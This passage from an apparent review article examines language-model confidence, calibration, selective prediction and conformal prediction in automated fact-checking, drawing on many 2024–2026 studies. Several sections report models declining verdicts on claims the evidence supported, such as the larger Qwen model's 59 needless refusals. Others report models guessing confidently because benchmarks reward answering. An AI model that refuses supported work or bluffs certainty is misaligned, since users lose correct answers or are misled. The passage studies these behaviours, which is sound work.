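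| Cross-examination | 0.171 | 0.747 | 0.112 |
| Claim by claim, with correction | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.412 |

On trivia questions, the claim-by-claim method had almost no calibration error, but its Brier score was worse than that of the uncorrected probabilities (0.208 against 0.163). It was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the uncorrected probabilities would have been a better guide to which answers to recheck.

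The corrections also sometimes increased calibration error on trivia, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that they substantially reduced it for every model. Platt scaling more than doubled GPT-4o's error, and the claim-by-claim method raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.046 to 0.200.

Every method except cross-examination had a higher calibration error on the misconceptions, though only slightly higher for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the 0.412 error to false premises, arguing that GPT-4o fluently stated falsehoods and that the method reproduced the model's misplaced confidence. They recommend adding an active check, such as cross-examination or a search for evidence. Cross-examination worked well for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but its error was 0.506 for Llama and 0.997 for Mistral.

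Two details in the published results weaken the explanation about false premises. First, the claim-by-claim figures for GPT-4o reflect different signals, since confidence depended entirely on recurrence for trivia and entirely on the separate check for misconceptions. Second, the average error rate, calculated as the system commits to more answers in order of confidence, was only 0.002 for the misconceptions, even though confidence ranked those answers worse than chance. That is possible only if nearly every answer counted as right, in which case an error of 0.412 would mean that GPT-4o was far too cautious. The result is therefore a good reason not to assume that a correction will work on new material, but it is weak evidence that models are confidently wrong about false premises. The altered news questions described earlier are better evidence that false premises mislead models, though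 that study didn't measure confidence.

Correcting a model's scores can improve its verdicts without making its uncertainty estimates reliable. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) studied a related task, scoring whether a claim is worth checking. They adjusted each score by the model's average error on similar claims that people had labelled. This raised a small model's F1 from 0.568 to 0.760 on statements from presidential debates. But the ranges meant to be right 95% of the time were right only 47% to 69% of the time.

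### Small models answer more and know less

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of professionally checked claims, measured confidence differently, by how often a model gave a clear verdict. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, which 174 fact-checking organisations had rated true or false between 2009 and 2023. The models ranged from Llama-2 7B to OpenAI's o1-preview, and none could search. The study left out claims with intermediate ratings, so it offers little evidence of how models handle them.

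Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users' questions. Each gave the claim followed by "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the claim's language. The fourth was an instruction to act as a professional fact-checker. For the first three prompts, two people read each reply and recorded whether it called the claim true, false or did neither. Replies containing words such as "probably" or "partly" counted as neither.

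The smallest models gave clear verdicts on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o's clear verdicts were right up to 89% of the time, but it gave them on fewer than 40% of claims under some conditions. The counts below show the difference per 100 Portuguese claims. They assume that the paper's accuracy figures for these two models, 81% and 63%, also refer to Portuguese.

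| Model | Right | Wrong | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 5 | 73 |
| Llama-2 7B | 52 | 30 | 18 |

The small model gave more than twice as many correct verdicts and six times as many wrong ones. A reader who sees one of its verdicts can't tell whether it is right.

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves and skilled people underrate themselves. The comparison is reasonable for overconfidence, because a model that gives verdicts on 88% of claims and gets 40% of those wrong is answering too often. It is doubtful for underconfidence, because a model that answers 40 claims in 100 and gets 36 of them right is underconfident only if it could also have answered many of the other 60 correctly.

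The study's scoring also treats a hedged answer such as "probably false" as a refusal to give a verdict. Such an answer still gives the reader useful information, and a model that is right 70% of the time when it says "probably false" is well calibrated. Size may not be the only reason some models are cautious and others overconfident. The paper's examples of cautious models come from OpenAI and its examples of overconfident ones from Meta and Mistral, so the companies' training methods may also matter.

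The fact-checker prompt made every model's clear verdicts more accurate, but it also made the small models answer more often, sometimes when they should have held back. With this prompt, o1-preview gave clear verdicts on 72% of claims and 84% of those verdicts were right, so it was wrong on about 12 claims in every 100. At November 2024 prices, it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, against $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than 10 cents for the smallest models. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will use the least reliable checkers. This is a fair concern, though those prices and models are now two years old.

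Accuracy also varied with the region a claim was about. The researchers compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South. For five models, including o1-preview and three sizes of Llama-2, clear verdicts were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about the South. GPT-4o's were 3.9% less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the larger models were also more cautious on claims about the South, giving 22% to 28% fewer clear verdicts, while the two smaller Llama models gave only about 12% fewer.

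Good calibration requires a model to be less confident about claims it is more likely to get wrong, so it was appropriate for the larger models to answer less often on such claims. As a result, however, people in poorer countries get fewer answers. The smaller Llama models kept answering nearly as often while their accuracy fell, which is worse for anyone who relies on their verdicts.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

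Most chatbot users never see a confidence figure, so they can judge how certain an answer is only from its wording. Asking the same question again is one way to test whether that wording is justified.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this in 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

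- factuality, meaning whether the claims were accurate and represented the evidence correctly
- transparency, which included communicating uncertainty and citing good sources
- timeliness, which included recognising that information might be out of date
- consistency over time and across different wordings of the question
- civic responsibility, meaning balance and not amplifying misinformation on questions that matter to democracy

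Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or an official figure. Some also described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

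If a chatbot's answer changes when the facts haven't, that is a sign of uncertainty, even if each answer sounds certain. If a chatbot answers the same yes-or-no question "yes" on seven days and "no" on three, it is right on at most seven of the ten days. If it expresses complete certainty every time, its confidence exceeds its accuracy over those days by at least 30 percentage points. Someone who asked on only one day couldn't tell, because they saw only one of the answers.

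A chatbot's verdict can change for good reasons, such as a new law or a corrected web page. It may also change because the chatbot's search found different pages that day or because the company updated the model, but neither should alter a careful checker's verdict. The stale answers show the opposite problem, since a chatbot that keeps giving last year's figure is consistent but out of date. Consistency alone therefore can't show that an answer is right, and a benchmark has to record when the facts changed.

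Missing caveats are a separate kind of overconfidence. For example, the statement that people in the UK pay for prescriptions is true only in England. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the omission if the chatbot left out the same condition each time.

### How consistent are the newest models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured the consistency of 18 late-2026 models. The researchers ran 544 simple prompts, in groups of four close variants, several times on each model. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

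The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a group of prompt variants counted only if the model answered every variant correctly every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The weakest model scored 80 points lower on what it could do every time than on what it could do at least once.

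The error rates on these prompts aren't error rates for fact-checking. The prompts were harder than they looked, because each group began with one that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading pictures, which matters little for most written claims.

The top models' errors must be concentrated in a few groups. If every group required 16 correct answers (four runs of four variants) and errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would complete only 61% of the groups, and the top models did much better than that. The same five models scored 100% when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, which suggests that they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Repeating a question would therefore have exposed many of the errors. This may not be true of factual claims, where Meyer and colleagues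 found that models sometimes repeat the same mistake every time.

Tests of factual recall roughly show how often new models are wrong without admitting doubt. The AA-Omniscience results discussed earlier show that current models differ widely in how readily they guess. But the test doesn't record a confidence percentage for each answer, so these results don't measure calibration.

### Do tests reward guessing?

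*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for confident errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their argument is mathematical and concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test:

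rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements / possible errors) − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration, and they argue that it is small after this stage of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones and will make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

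A model could avoid such errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach it to. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Developers who train models to do well on these tests will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few specialised tests won't change this, and that the main benchmarks have to stop penalising uncertainty.

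The effect of a penalty is easy to calculate. If a wrong answer costs *w* points and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, which is positive only if

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This discourages guessing on questions such as a person's birthday, where a guess is usually wrong, but not on true/false claims, where a random guess is right about half the time. A fact-checking test with two labels would need to deduct three points to discourage answers that are less than 75% likely to be right.

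The AVeriTeC contests described earlier fit the argument, because a system that never answered "not enough evidence" lost little.

But the incentive can't be the only explanation. Developers compete on many of the same public benchmarks, yet in Epoch AI's run of SimpleQA Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer most of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost none. Companies can evidently train a model to decline more often if they accept lower scores. GPT-4's caution in the study by Qazi and colleagues is further evidence of this.

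The argument also explains unhedged answers better than it explains inflated percentages. A test that counts only right answers doesn't reward a model for stating 95% instead of 60%, because the percentage doesn't affect the score. Models may have had little training in stating a percentage that matches their accuracy. In that case, removing the reward for guessing would make them decline to answer more often but wouldn't necessarily improve the percentages they state. Scoring the percentages, as forecasting contests do, should help more.

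### What forecasting contests show

Forecasters give probabilities for future events and are scored on how well those probabilities match the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
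|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer difference is tiny, but the teams may still have differed in skill. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval from roughly six points in the bots' favour to six in the professionals', which excludes gaps as large as those of early 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar finding from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

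The near tie was between teams. Individual bots were weaker, and four of the ten professionals beat every one of them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing which bots to include also mattered. A single chatbot giving one answer doesn't benefit from being part of a team or from that selection.

These results are good evidence that systems built on language models can produce useful probabilities, so the overconfidence measured in older models is avoidable. A bot that was often certain and wrong would have lost too many points to keep up with professionals. The contests also avoid the leaks that affect many fact-checking tests, because the bots make their forecasts before anyone has published the answer.

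It is less certain how far this skill carries over to checking claims. A forecasting score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so a bot could match a professional's score while being worse calibrated. Developers also build these bots to give probabilities, while a chatbot asked "Is this true?" usually gives a verdict without one.

Forecasting questions also differ from the claims in fact-checking because they come with rules for deciding the answer and a date when it will be known. Developers can therefore check whether their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and adjust the system. A claim about last month's unemployment figures could provide similar feedback, since official statistics will settle it. But the right verdict on a half-truth may never become clear, and fact-checkers' ratings, the nearest substitute for a known answer, are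 least consistent for those claims.

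## When should a system decline to give a verdict?

A system that declines to judge the claims it is least confident about should make fewer mistakes on the rest, provided those are the claims it most often gets wrong. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against rejected cases.

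A selective system picks the most likely verdict, then decides whether to give it. Usually, it gives the verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of claims that get a verdict. It should also raise *selective accuracy*, the share of those verdicts that are right. *Risk* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

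The example checker used earlier to explain calibration gave 200 verdicts at three levels of confidence, so it has three possible thresholds.

| Gives a verdict at | Coverage | Right | Selective accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 50% | 82 of 100 | 82% | 18% |
| 80% or more | 80% | 127 of 160 | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| 60% or more | 100% | 153 of 200 | 76.5% | 23.5% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage, and a smaller area under it is better. This checker's curve is nearly flat. Declining half the claims lowers the risk by only 5.5 points, because the right and wrong verdicts have similar confidence. If every right verdict had higher confidence than every wrong one, the checker could answer 76.5% of the claims without error. Like AUROC, the curve would stay the same after recalibration.

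A better confidence signal can let a system answer many more questions at the same error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared two signals for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of science questions. When the model answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 36.9% if average token probability decided which ones to skip, and 27.1% if the model's judgement of its own answers did. With the error rate limited to 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first signal and 46.3% using the second. The second signal helped much less on TruthfulQA, the set built around misconceptions, where summing the token probabilities worked better than either.

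Declining to give a verdict doesn't always reduce errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, found that language models wrongly flagged fewer genuine references as they declined more often. But another tool, bibtex-updater, wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine references whether or not it declined the doubtful ones.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives only weak support for its conclusion that declining to answer sharply reduces error on scientific claims. On biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, dropping the least confident fifth of answers raised the error rate among the rest for all six models tested. GPT-4o mini's rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. On SciFact claims, the error rate with GPT-5.2 did fall, from about 60% to 51%. But a version of the system that ignored the evidence and never committed to a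 verdict scored 100% on those claims, so every reference label was apparently "not enough information". The same small model also did the judging whichever model was being tested, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 itself recognises doubtful claims.

### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong verdict is. The rule in the previous section for tests that penalise wrong answers applies here too. If a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs *L* and declining earns 0, a system should answer only when its chance *p* of being right is high enough that

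*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%.

The rule depends on the true chance that a verdict is right, but a system has only its confidence to go on. The example checker's verdicts at 95% confidence pass the 90% threshold, with an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.5 each. But only 82% of them were right, so the actual average was 0.82 − 0.18 × 9, or −0.8. Over 100 such verdicts, the checker would lose 80 points instead of gaining the expected 50. If its confidence were recalibrated to 82%, it would decline to give any of these verdicts and lose no points.

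Using the same penalty for every error is also a simplification. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that endorsing a false scientific claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. A developer who agrees could set the penalty *L* at 9 for a wrong "supported" verdict and 3 for a wrong "refuted" verdict. The system would then need 90% confidence to answer "supported" and 75% to answer "refuted".

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the test's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Models may not follow such instructions exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, was more likely to decline than to answer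 only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under the same scoring rule, that cutoff makes sense only if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 times what a right one earns. When given a threshold, the model put too little weight on its own confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

Developers can instead train a model with a penalty for wrong answers, but this fixes the threshold. As *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, each penalty produces one balance between accuracy and coverage, and an earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty it studied. The threshold is easier to adjust if a program applies it to the model's confidence afterwards, as long as somebody has checked the calibration.

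### An agent that declined six claims

A July 2026 study by Yang tested whether declining to give a verdict makes a strong model more reliable. It used 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight areas that included history, medicine, mathematics and common misconceptions. The study compared four methods, all using GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Three methods required a verdict of true or false on every claim. The fourth was an agent that could search the web, search academic papers and run code for up to eight rounds, and could also answer "uncertain". That answer depended on the model's own assessment of whether the evidence was good enough, not on a formula or threshold.

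| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 97.9% | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Agent that could decline | 87 | 2 | 6 | 97.8% | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

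Declining did not improve accuracy here. The agent and plain search each made two errors, but search gave six more correct verdicts. Under the scoring rule above, search scores 93 − 2*L* and the agent 87 − 2*L*, so search is six points ahead whatever the value of *L*. Because search made only two errors in total, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims the agent declined.

A fairer comparison would have let search decline six claims too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage, by adjusting one system's threshold until it answers as often as the other. Yang didn't do this, but search would have done at least as well as the agent. In the worst case, search would have declined six claims it had right, leaving it with 87 right and 2 wrong, the same as the agent.

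The agent's last three scores look worse than they should because Yang's scoring penalises every "uncertain" answer. Without the six claims it declined to judge, the agent's Brier score would be about 0.024, close to that of search.

Three of the declined claims were true and three were false. The agent relied on web pages, news or forums for five of them and on academic papers for one. Yang interprets the decision to decline as caution about weak evidence. That may be right, but the agent also relied on web sources for most of the other claims.

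The test was too easy to show much about whether declining helps, because a method that makes only two errors has almost none for declining to prevent. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need about 2,300 claims per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take about 200, so harder claims would help more than extra easy ones. The claims should include new ones that no fact-checker has covered and some for which the evidence is inadequate. Every claim in Yang's set was true or false, so declining could never count as correct.

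### The cost of declining too often

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave several open models 300 AVeriTeC claims together with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. They chose 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, and 45 for each of the two rarer labels. They then gave two of the models only the unrelated passages, so the appropriate response was nearly always to decline.

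| Model | Verdicts with evidence | Right | Wrong | Verdicts without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 153 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 118 | 28 | 21 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 57 | 22 | not tested |

The larger Qwen model declined more often in both conditions, which helped when the evidence was missing but was usually a mistake when it was there. It answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims. One of the 59 was the claim that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque were sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger model declined. The smaller model called this a minor gap and answered "supported", as the annotators had.

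The smaller model was right on 186 claims and the larger on 156, counting correct "not enough information" answers. But accuracy counts a wrong verdict and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a correct verdict earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong verdict loses *L* points, the smaller model scores 153 − 50*L* and the larger 118 − 28*L*. The larger model, which is more cautious, therefore scores higher once *L* exceeds about 1.6. With *L* = 9, both scores are far below zero, so a program that declined every claim would score higher than either model.

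A model that declines more often isn't necessarily more reliable when it does give a verdict, though. Nemotron gave the fewest verdicts, and only 72% of them were right, compared with 75% for the smaller Qwen model. Some of the larger models' reluctance may also come from the set-up, because the researchers had developed the instructions with the smallest model and had switched off step-by-step reasoning. Rules that turn correct verdicts into "not enough information", like those described in an earlier section, also leave more claims without a verdict, but they don't make the model itself more cautious.

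### Returning several labels

When a system has ruled out some labels but can't choose between the others, declining to give any verdict discards that information. *Conformal prediction* instead returns a set of labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%.

To set this up, a developer needs some claims with known verdicts, here 19. For each one, the model gives every label a probability, and the claim's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. A high score means that the correct label surprised the model. The cut-off is one of these scores, chosen by a rule that *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. For *N* claims and an allowed error rate *α*, it is the score in this position, counting from the smallest:

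(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

With 19 claims and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.80, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 20%.

| New claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 93% | 2% | 2% | refuted |
| Second | 5% | 62% | 8% | 25% | refuted, conflicting evidence |
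| Third | 30% | 26% | 23% | 21% | all four |

If the new claim is no different in kind from the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking. The score is therefore no higher than the cut-off 18 times out of 20, so the set includes the right label 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. With only eight known claims, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to return every label every time. Always listing the two most likely labels would be simpler, but *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) notes that a user couldn't then choose the error rate in advance.

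Papers on the method use "coverage" for the 90%, meaning the share of label sets that contain the right label, not the share of claims that get a verdict or the share of single-label verdicts that are right. Suppose a system returns all four labels for 60 claims out of 100 and a single label for the other 40, of which 30 are right. The right label is in 90 of the 100 sets, which meets the 90% target, but a quarter of the single-label verdicts are wrong. To limit that error rate, a developer has to set the threshold on it directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the task as answering as many queries as possible while meeting a limit on risk.

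Nechita's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2026), applied conformal prediction to PolitiFact's six ratings. It used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and more than 10,000 claims made between 2007 and January 2026. When the models had only the claim, the sets of possible ratings at the 90% level typically included both true and false labels. Such a set is useless as a verdict, but it shows that the model couldn't separate true from false, which a single confident label would have hidden. When the models also had PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets became small enough to help a human fact-checker. But if the article states the rating, a model may be copying it, as with the summaries that DeVerna and colleagues supplied. The 90% guarantee also covers only whether the set contains PolitiFact's rating,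 which another fact-checker might dispute.

### When new claims are different

The counting argument fails if new claims aren't like the ones used to set the cut-off. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that the sets then tend to be too small and to miss the right label more often than the guarantee allows.

A change in the mix of claims is enough to cause this, as it is with recalibration. If a system's sets contain the right label for 95% of simple claims and 70% of claims that need research, the average falls from 90% to 75% when the share of simple claims drops from 80% to 20%. The guarantee applied only to the average, so the sets were already falling short on claims that need research before the mix changed.

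Lin and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to known claims that resemble the new ones. This suits fact-checking because it needs a batch of new claims but not their verdicts. It produced more reliable sets of answers on a multiple-choice exam for language models. But it corrects only for changes in the questions. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the questions stayed the same, but the model first saw other AI agents unanimously give a wrong answer. The model's sets of answers then contained the right one 74% of the time instead of 90%. A fact-checking model that reads a dozen web pages repeating the same falsehood might be affected similarly.

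The size of the loss is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of sets containing the right answer fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests for a change in the data detected one in all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which systems would fail.

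For longer texts, a program can split the text into single claims and delete those that score below a cut-off set in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that this guarantee also failed when the material changed or contained distracting passages. At strict settings, the filter often left the text empty or useless. The usual measure counts an empty text as fully factual, so they proposed also reporting how often any text is left.

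### What to do with a declined claim

**Searching again** makes sense if evidence probably exists and the first search missed it. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a system for checking short videos, keeps adding evidence until it has enough, and answers "insufficient" only when it runs out of material. The system by Wang and colleagues described earlier searches longest for the claims its model is least certain about. However, searching again often changes little. In a preliminary test by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model searched once more for each of 100 claims, and no verdict went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Stronger models probably search better, but they can't find evidence that hasn't been published.

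When one procedure declines to give a verdict, a second may give a correct one. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a "Tribunal", in which some model calls propose quotations for and against a claim, another judges them, and a program works out the verdict. With the small Qwen model in every role, the Tribunal reached no verdict on 132 of the 300 claims. The same model was right on 63 of those when asked directly for a verdict. Using the direct verdict whenever the Tribunal declined gave 195 right answers, against 164 for the Tribunal alone. Asking the model five times and taking the majority verdict did just as well, with 196 right answers for a similar amount of computation.

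**Asking a person** is worthwhile only if the reviewer is accurate enough to justify the effort. Take *L* = 9, count a right verdict as 1, and subtract 0.2 for the effort of each review. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time then scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 − 0.2, or 0.3 on average. Since declining is now worth 0.3 instead of 0, the system should answer only when it is more than 93% likely to be right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would score −0.2, so leaving the claim without a verdict would be better. This standard is demanding, given that the specialists in the DeepFact study, working alone, were right on only 61% of the hidden test claims. Reviewers would do less harm if they could also decline.

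Yang warns that declining to give a verdict can shift work to human reviewers. The larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 58 more claims than the smaller one and gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts. At the DeepFact specialists' rate of about 25 minutes per claim, reviewing the extra 58 would take about 24 hours, or a little over an hour for each error avoided. A newsroom might accept spending that much time on a claim about a vaccine, but probably not on every post a reader sends in.

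When a system declines to give a verdict, it should report what is known and what is missing. This takes little effort, can be done right away, and is close to what professionals want. According to research that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, fact-checkers ask that automated explanations name the evidence and state what is uncertain or missing. For the bacon claim, a system could report that a court sentenced two men to eight months each for the attack, but that the evidence it found doesn't name them. A reader learns far more from this than from "not enough information", and a reviewer knows to look up the names.

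Such a statement is only as reliable as the model's reading of the evidence. In the test without the annotators' evidence, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365, and the Tribunal running on the small model treated this as proof that the claim came from a prank site. It answered "refuted" and cited a genuine quotation unrelated to the claim.

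## How do verdicts hold up when they are demanded within seconds?

X users who doubt a post can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, and usually get a public answer in about a minute. In early 2026, Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on 78% of the posts people asked about and declined to judge 2.1%. In the latest comparison with professional fact-checkers, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. That is a better record than Grok's best-known mistakes suggest. Most of those mistakes involve pictures and video from breaking news, and checking those is a different problem from checking a statement.

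### What a deadline changes

A quick checker can use only the evidence that exists when someone asks, and for a new claim there may be none. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined Grok's first three months in X's threads, from March to May 2025. Users who asked Grok to verify a post did so a median of six hours after it went up. Community Notes that became visible took a median of 21 hours.

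In *Fact-check?*, Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren found the same sequence in January and February 2026. Of 968 posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually had a visible note, only 55 had one when the first user asked. Contributors often wrote a note quickly, but other users had to rate it before it could appear.

Early reports also conflict. Officials may give three different casualty figures in a morning, and a dozen websites may repeat the first one, which makes a guess look well supported. Pictures tend to circulate without the photographer's name, the place or the date, so a checker has nothing to compare them with. A verdict that was reasonable when it was posted may be wrong a few hours later, but it stays in the thread, and the person who asked for it may no longer be following the story.

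The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did well on same-day news that the BBC had already reported, so recency alone isn't the difficulty. Chatbots do worse on new false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims then in the news more than 28% of the time. In NPR's July test, where some of the narratives were seven months old, chatbots left only 7% unchallenged. Fact-checkers had had more time to publish by then, but the two tests also used different chatbots and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of time.

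### Checking a speech while someone is giving it

In a speech or broadcast, the claim arrives as sound, so software has several jobs to do before it can start checking.

| Stage | What the software does | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech into text | Hears "fifteen" as "fifty" |
| Speaker separation | Works out who is talking | Credits a remark to the opponent |
| Claim detection | Picks out statements worth checking | Misses a claim phrased as a question |
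| Rewriting | Adds context so the claim stands alone | Takes "he" to mean the wrong person |
| Retrieval | Finds evidence | Finds last year's figure |
| Verdict | Compares the claim with the evidence and displays a label | Shows the label when the speaker is on another subject |

*LiveFC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system for live audio, built from small models with help from staff at the company Factiverse. Its developers ran it on the live stream of a 2024 political debate, where it detected every claim that human fact-checkers had picked out and retrieved useful evidence for verifying them. This is good recall, but a system could achieve it by flagging every sentence. Precision matters just as much on a live broadcast, because each needless check delays the others and distracts the viewer.

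Putta and colleagues published detailed timings for ClaimCheck, the small-model system described in the first section. They call it real-time, but it checks typed claims and so skips the first few stages. The accuracy figures are for AVeriTeC's development claims.

| Set-up | Average time per claim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 127 seconds | 76.0% (100 claims) |
| Qwen3-4B | 66 seconds | 76.4% |
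| Qwen3-4B without step-by-step reasoning | 61 seconds | 54.0% (100 claims) |
| o4-mini | 32 seconds | 67.0% (100 claims) |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's search, outside ClaimCheck | 1 second | 74.6% |

Turning off the model's reasoning saved five seconds but lowered accuracy on the same 100 claims from 75% to 54%. Even on live television, saving five seconds doesn't justify that loss. Replacing the small Qwen model with one eight times as large doubled the time without improving accuracy. GPT-4o was by far the fastest, but leaked fact-checks helped it, and those won't exist for a new claim in a live speech. The o4-mini figure may be unfair to that model, because Putta and colleagues wrote their instructions for Qwen.

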